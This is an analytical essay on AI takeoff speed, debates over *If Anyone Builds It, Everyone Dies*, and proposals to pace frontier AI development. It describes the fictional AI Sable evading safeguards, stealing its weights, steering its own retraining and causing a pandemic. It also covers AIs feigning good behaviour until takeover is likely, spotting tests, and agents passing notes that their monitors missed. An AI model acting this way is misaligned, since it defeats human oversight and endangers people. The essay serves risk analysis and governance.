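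Collier recalls an older version of the second premise that depended on a leap, in which an AI's values would change suddenly while it rapidly improved itself. Harms doesn't remember that ever being the argument, and says the problem was always that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them. Whoever is right about the history, the present version doesn't depend on self-improvement. Harms accepts that slow progress might give people time to learn how to align AI (to give it the goals they intend) before it becomes dangerous. So speed affects how likely the second premise is to be true, though the premise doesn't assume any particular speed.

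An AI could also gain control gradually, by doing more and more of the work that people depend on. It also doesn't have to be a single AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman systems around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily.

Time appears only in the fourth premise. People might fail to correct a mistake because events move too fast, because they don't know anything is wrong, or because they know but can't agree to stop. A sudden leap would cause the first failure, but the other two can happen at any speed.

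### From an explosion to a discontinuity

In the first published version of the review, Collier called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" and complained that the book barely explains why we should expect one. Collier argued that progress in neural networks had been fairly steady and predictable, and that AI had already spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, where Yudkowsky had once predicted it would spend almost no time.

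Harms answered by going through a summary that another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, had written of the book. Its first four points are that superintelligence is possible, that AI minds are alien and poorly understood, that training can't reliably make them nice, and that nearly any AI would want power. Harms found that none of these depends on the speed of takeoff. Harms thought Collier might see a dependence only in the fifth point, that people get just one chance.

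Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in the book's online supplement, which a reader quoted in a 2025 LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*. They think rapid self-improvement is fairly likely, but their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They add that possible thresholds are a reason to act early, and offer the comparison that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to finish the trip.

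Harms's reply shows that the intelligence explosion is not one of the book's premises, but it doesn't establish that those premises are strong enough to support the conclusion that catastrophe is practically certain.

Collier's response to Harms focused on that gap. Collier agreed that the review's original wording was too extreme, and it now refers to "fast takeoff". But Collier still held that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it. Without one, Collier found the case for doom plausible but could not see how doom could be certain. Collier thought that gradual progress gives a fairly strong argument that people might be fine, and that the book doesn't answer it adequately.

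Collier also said it would have been fine to make the weaker claim that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. This is the most important point in the exchange for the argument from retraining, because Collier expects gradual progress and wrote a hostile review of the book, yet still thinks the danger is too great. Without the assumption of a sudden leap, the claim that catastrophe is certain is weaker, but a serious risk remains.

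### The AI that waits

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters to a story about an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, sets it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable evades its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights and runs it unmonitored. It later gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Harms says that the story contains nothing like an intelligence explosion until Sable already controls the planet, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument didn't need one.

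The story still looked discontinuous to Collier, because one night an AI suddenly has a new ability and a new desire to escape. Another participant replied that the difference is one of degree. Galvanic's engineers had made three technical advances, about as many as separate one real generation of models from the next, and the book mentions AI models as far back as 2024 that had thoughts about avoiding retraining. Collier had also claimed that Sable invents a non-human language for its reasoning, but the engineers had built it to reason that way. A third participant noted, however, that Sable's way of thinking does change during the night, which makes it more capable and causes the monitoring tools to fail. The story therefore includes a sudden failure of safeguards, though not an intelligence explosion.

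According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with AI in Context's own retelling, Sable changes itself through Galvanic's training rather than by fine-tuning itself. It knows that Galvanic will train it the next day on its answers to a set of maths problems. While solving them, it repeats the thoughts it wants future versions of itself to have, so that the training will strengthen those thoughts. Galvanic plans and pays for this training and can watch every hour of it, and only what the training teaches is hidden.

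Sable also considers improving itself much further and decides against it, in a passage on page 135 of the book that Vaniver points to in the LessWrong discussion. Sable has not solved its own alignment problem, so it can't be sure that a smarter version would share its goals, just as Galvanic can't be sure that Sable shares Galvanic's goals.

This problem is worse for an AI that retrains than for the classical seed AI. A program that edits its own code can replace one part, such as its memory, without changing the part that contains its goals. An AI that trains a successor from random weights gets billions of new numbers, and unless it can read them much better than people can, it won't know the successor's goals. Fine-tuning changes less, but it can still change goals, and Sable's trick depends on that. Some AIs might therefore hold back from self-improvement even if training were quick.

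This is only partly reassuring. Sable holds back from improving itself but not from taking over, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it with a differently trained model may have a reason to act sooner. The developer may also order a reluctant AI to build a successor. The book includes an imagined argument among officials about whether to do this before another country does.

### Only one try

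Collier wrote that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people will have more than one chance to align superintelligence. Harms found this confusing and compared the situation to an asteroid detected late. Engineers' experience from launching many spacecraft helps, but they still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid because everyone dies if they miss.

The analogy separates two questions that the book's phrase "one shot" tends to combine. One is whether people could recover from a failure. If an AI takes over the world, they can't, whether it was built in a week or over thirty years. The other is how much they can learn beforehand, which depends on how closely earlier systems resemble the one that could take over.

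Collier replied that Harms's answer is true by definition and obscures the real question of when an AI becomes able to take over. There may be no particular level of intelligence at which this happens, because it also depends on how well people and other AI systems defend themselves. Biologists told Collier that the bioengineering in such stories would need many slow, real-world experiments. If they are right, AI could be better than human experts for a long time and still be unable to defeat everyone, and people could learn from any failed attempts.

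But there may be few failed attempts to learn from. As Harms notes, an AI that can't take over has no reason to try, so the first dangerous system might also be the first to scheme seriously. If an AI with bad goals will try to take over only when its chance of success is above 90%, it will behave like an AI with good goals until then, and even ten years of good behaviour would provide little evidence about which kind it is. Testers could look for attempts in situations where the AI wrongly believes it can win, but a capable AI may recognise those situations as tests.

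Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be fatal. Collier similarly criticizes their book's claim that "deep" capabilities will defeat "shallow" tricks for controlling them. Describing the capabilities as deep and the controls as shallow assumes that the controls will lose, without providing evidence about real systems.

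Retraining complicates this dispute, because the discontinuity Collier has in mind is a gap between one system and the next, and slow training can make that gap wider. Suppose capability grows eightfold a year, about the recent rate for METR's time horizon:

| Time between models | Improvement from one model to the next |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 4% |
| 3 months | 68% |
| 1 year | 8-fold |

A safety method that worked on last week's model will probably work on one that is 4% better. It is much less certain to work on one that is eight times better, even if the yearly rate of improvement is the same. A developer can narrow the gap between tested models by testing copies of the weights saved during training. If it tests only finished models, long training runs will slow progress but still leave large jumps between models.

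More tries can also mean more chances to fail. Suppose ten successive systems are each able to take over, and each has a 95% chance of having safe goals. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If developers learn enough from each system to halve the risk from the next, the chance rises to about 90%. So gradual progress helps mainly if people survive the first system and learn quickly from each one.

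### Losing control without a leap

Some arguments for catastrophe start from slow progress. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, since it means growing by 19% a year. Christiano expected AI to transform the world visibly before it became overwhelmingly powerful, though according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

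In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety, and a company can measure profit more easily than whether its customers are better off. As AI systems get better at improving the measured results, those results become a worse guide to what people wanted. People may notice this, but AI systems also manage the information and institutions people would use to fix it. People lose control over a period of years, although no single system has to hide anything or plan a takeover.

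In the second scenario, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, because that is a good way to score well. They behave well while people can still replace them. Society's dependence on them grows slowly and in public view, until it couldn't recover if they all failed together. Then a war or some other shock suddenly sets off such a failure.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each employer or government has a reason to switch. People then lose influence without any scheming, even if every AI does roughly what its owner asks. A state that lives on oil revenue is a partial example, since it can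 more easily ignore its citizens than a state that lives on their taxes. The effects also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers have less reason to support laws that protect workers, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to resist them.

*nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* reaches a similarly bleak conclusion even after granting a smooth takeoff and several other optimistic assumptions. It argues that people would move as slowly as plants compared with AI systems, and that it would be hard for the systems not to take people's things. The essay predicts, without much confidence, that most people alive today would find the outcome sad and that it would come within their natural lifespans. It notes that Hanson expects similar dynamics but seems to think the result would be fine.

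These slower arguments avoid the weak points of the classical scenario. Their own weak point is that they have to explain why people who can see what is happening don't stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country or company that keeps people in charge may fall behind competitors that don't. That is plausible, but people have sometimes restrained competition with laws and treaties. Much depends on whether they would do so while their votes, work and property still gave them enough power.

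Other writers do rely on a leap. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a far more powerful kind of AI, which also needs much less compute, will appear suddenly in one place while the world is unprepared. The long training runs of today's language models are weak evidence against this prediction, because a different kind of AI might not need them.

### The case for slow, visible progress

Kraus expects progress towards superintelligence to be hard to miss. Lost jobs, deepfake scams, autonomous weapons and new data centres could alarm the public long before any AI could take over, and people might then demand regulation. Developers could also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Cheap, fast language models could read a stronger model's outputs, memory and messages for signs of malice, which would make it harder for that model to scheme in secret.

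The Sable story leaves out most of this. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, no meaningful AI regulation exists, and nobody suspects that AI is behind the cyberattacks or the plague. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic in December 2025. Less than a year later, one of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased Claude model, and conditions were closer to what Kraus expected. California had a law on frontier models, outside evaluators were examining the developers' research, and many of the developers' own employees were worried. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people worked out that AI was responsible.

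But those agents had been passing each other notes for months, and OpenAI's monitoring had not flagged it. Warnings also help only if people act on them. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed slow takeoff in 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that visible warnings would bring a good response. The book's online supplement also says that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks. Kraus replies that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own. The claim is at least too broad to settle the matter, because people respond well to some shocks and badly to others, and some institutions respond much faster than others.

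Kraus also hopes that rival systems would keep any one AI in check. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. How much this helps depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind. If it grows 100-fold a year, the leader is about 3.2 times as capable. Ord points out that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. The delay from retraining protects against this, as long as it also applies to the leader.

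Rival AIs help only if they are on people's side. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would know how to align those AIs either, and that the AIs might cooperate and leave people out. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment may be enough to prevent this, since a conspiracy of many systems could fail if a few of them reported it. This seems right for systems with different training and developers, but it is less convincing for millions of copies of one model, which would probably share the same faults.

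### Hidden growth and hidden intentions

An AI can hide its intentions without hiding how capable it is becoming. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity. It has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do so. Its best strategy is to behave well for a year. The developer could publicly announce both doublings as good news without knowing what the AI intends.

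A 2008 exchange under Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff" shows how easily people confuse hidden growth with a hidden plan. Phil Goetz objected that someone who can't predict a takeoff quantitatively can't rule out one that lasts six months. Another reader replied that six months was unlikely, but that people still wouldn't be able to react, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it could take control extremely suddenly. If staying hidden means concealing rapid growth, the need for retraining is a good objection, since six months of large training runs would be hard to conceal from the staff who run them. But the reply still works if the AI only has to hide its plan until it attacks, as in Bostrom's covert preparation phase, even if its growth is slow and public.

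Training time and chip records can show that a developer has used 10^27 FLOP, and perhaps that it is training its third new model in a year, but not whether the finished model behaves well because it has good goals or because it is waiting for a chance to act on other ones. Finding that out requires testing the model in ways it doesn't recognise as tests, reading its reasoning or understanding its weights. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that even developers who find a problem may not be able to fix it.

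Long training runs give developers time to do this work and a natural point to stop if they find something wrong. But a developer could spend the whole three months training a model and learn nothing about its intentions.

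## How much time do people need to respond?

Long training runs give people time to respond, but this helps only if they can do so before the next model arrives. In the classical scenarios, "sudden" meant hours or days, but even a two-year takeoff is too sudden if the response takes three years. The speed of self-improvement is therefore better judged against response time than against a fixed number. It is too fast when AI capability changes faster than people can notice a problem, decide what to do and act.

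### Noticing, deciding and acting

Each of these steps causes a delay, and a developer may go on building new models during all three:

generations during the response = (time to notice + time to decide + time to act) ÷ generation time

Suppose a developer takes four weeks to discover a fault in a model, eleven weeks to decide to withdraw it and one week to withdraw it, sixteen weeks in total. If each generation takes a year to build, the successor is about a third finished by then. If each takes three months, a successor is already in use. If each takes two weeks, eight generations have passed, and if each is 20% more capable than the last, the newest model is 4.3 times as capable as the faulty one that helped to build it.

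In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't notice for months that its agents were passing notes, which accounted for most of the delay in responding. The break-in then led OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In other cases people know about a problem but take a long time to decide what to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed only to issue an order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, but it did so in March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash and more than four months after its first. Amodei has suggested modelling AI regulation on the FAA.

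### Models that arrive before the response

The table shows how many generations would pass during some real responses, at three different generation times:

| Response | Duration | One-year generations | Three-month generations | Two-week generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of a new model | 2 weeks | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Anthropic's decision to delay its next model | up to 11 weeks | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
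| California's SB 53, from bill to law in force | 12 months | 1 | 4 | 26 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to its rules for general-purpose models | 4.3 years | 4 | 17 | 112 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from first American draft to treaty in force | 4.5 years | 5 | 18 | 119 |

None of these durations includes the time people took to notice the problem. The two weeks for safety tests is only an example, since such tests take from days to several weeks.

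The figure for Anthropic counts the time from 12 September 2026, when Amodei publicly called for slower AI development, to 30 November, when he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model. The company must have decided somewhat earlier, because it had planned to start pretraining in November.

SB 53 was quick for a law, but California took almost 23 months, or about 50 two-week generations, counting from February 2024, when Wiener introduced the broader bill that the governor vetoed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of AI laws, found that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This suggests that a legislature trying to act quickly may be able to pass only a weak law.

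The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The original proposal contained no such rules. Lawmakers had to add them because the technology changed during the negotiations.

International agreements can be much faster when governments have prepared for them. American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on banning nuclear tests in 1958 and made little progress for years. In July 1963 they agreed on a partial ban in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October.

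### Ten times the pace, without an explosion

The number of generations can be misleading, because one large step may change more than ten small ones. In an example from Ord that involves no explosion, AI makes human researchers' progress ten times as fast. If they would reach capability A(t) by time t on their own, they reach A(10t) with AI. The curve keeps its basic shape, but each year brings what would have been a decade of progress.

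At that pace, 20 weeks' worth of ordinary progress would happen during a two-week safety test. Ten years' worth would happen in the twelve months that SB 53 took, and 43 years' worth in the EU's 4.3 years. Research at Anthropic is still far from this, since METR estimated that its pace had only about doubled over a year.

A tenfold speed-up would matter less if everything else sped up too. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to understand what is happening. Larger jumps between models would also give people fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

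In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the negotiators had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

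MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the same century at its normal speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This version is closer to what they expect, because technology speeds up while human thought and institutional schedules do not. They worry that people would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another without time to learn by trial and error, but they don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

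### Preparing to slow down

The test-ban talks suggest that doing the slow work in advance is one way to respond faster. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

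Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories are asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Tools for slowing down could greatly shorten the time people need to act, but they would do less to shorten the time people need to notice a problem or agree that it justifies using the tools.

In early September, the lead sponsors of three recent state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They described coordinated pacing as probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

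### A wait between models

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it to improve alignment. He also fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. A bill introduced the day he wrote this would take effect only at the end of that period, even if it moved as quickly as SB 53.

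In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law for frontier developers. It would tie further progress to progress on safety and require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit on self-improvement. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a developer can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

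If a developer would otherwise use each new model immediately, the wait adds directly to the generation time. The effect is greatest when generations are short. Suppose a generation takes two weeks without a wait and improves capability by 20%:

| Wait | Generation time | Improvement in a year | Time for capability to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | about 115-fold | 53 days |
| 14 days | 28 days | 11-fold | 3.5 months |
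| 60 days | 74 days | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 90 days | 104 days | 1.9-fold | 13 months |

With a 90-day wait between generations, capability takes slightly longer to double than SB 53 took to become law. The wait also means that each generation takes at least 90 days, which rules out the most explosive kind of growth. If generations already take three months, the same wait only halves the pace.

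These figures probably overstate the benefit. During the wait, people and older models would continue the research, so the next model might improve by more than 20%. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the rule would also cover only "significantly more capable" models. If "significantly" meant 50% better than the previous model, a developer could make one 20% improvement after another without ever waiting. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would close this loophole.

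Ninety days is long enough to test a model and decide whether to hold it back, but far too short to pass a new law. The government would therefore need to already have the power to stop a dangerous model when one is found. Under Amodei's plan, required testing would come with the power to block both releases and training inside the company.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This probably explains why Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one he recommends for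 everyone.

According to Parekh, Amodei also believes American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A developer with three-month generations and a 90-day wait would spend about half of each year waiting. If that halved its progress and Chinese developers didn't wait, it could lose its lead in one to two years. Amodei wants tighter export controls to slow Chinese developers down. He rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

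### Objections to the plan

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep competitors out. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't directly burden small newcomers. A wait that applied only to record-setting models might help rivals catch up with the leader.

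The charge is stronger against an earlier bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court case adds another delay, and evidence of imminent danger may arrive too late. Anthropic said it would revise part of the bill.

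In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily and argued for disciplining them through product liability instead of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability can make a company more careful beforehand, but courts usually act after the harm. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, which seems right for harms too large for any company to pay for.

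A company that voluntarily slows down alone may fall behind, while companies that slow down together may break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A wait required by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with its rivals.

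Others think AI companies shouldn't set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the leading company proposes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. On that view, the company could still approve a model it should have held back, even with a longer interval between models.

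### Could AI help people respond faster?

People may be able to respond faster than they do now, because AI systems can already help them find and fix problems. According to Parekh, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found many of them. A government could use similar help to review a developer's tests, compare proposed rules or look for loopholes in a draft law.

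Amdahl's law limits the gain here too. If drafting and analysis take half of the twelve months needed to pass a law, and AI makes that half ten times as fast, the law still takes 6.6 months. Much of the remaining time goes to consultation, negotiation and votes, partly so that people can object. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but think human brains and institutional schedules would still hold back good decisions. They recommend building tools for collective decision-making early and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.

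AI advice is least reliable when the problem is the AI itself. If officials ask a model whether its successor is safe, and both models have the same hidden fault, a quick answer could be worse than no answer. Asking models from several developers would reduce this risk, though people would still need a way to check the answers.

People can save more time by making some decisions in advance. The last part of Amodei's plan would set capability thresholds and block developers from training or deploying models that crossed them unless safety and security had improved to match. Legislators could spend a year arguing about the thresholds, and a regulator could then apply them in days. But somebody would still have to detect that a model had crossed one, which is difficult if the model can recognise when it is being tested and hide what it can do.
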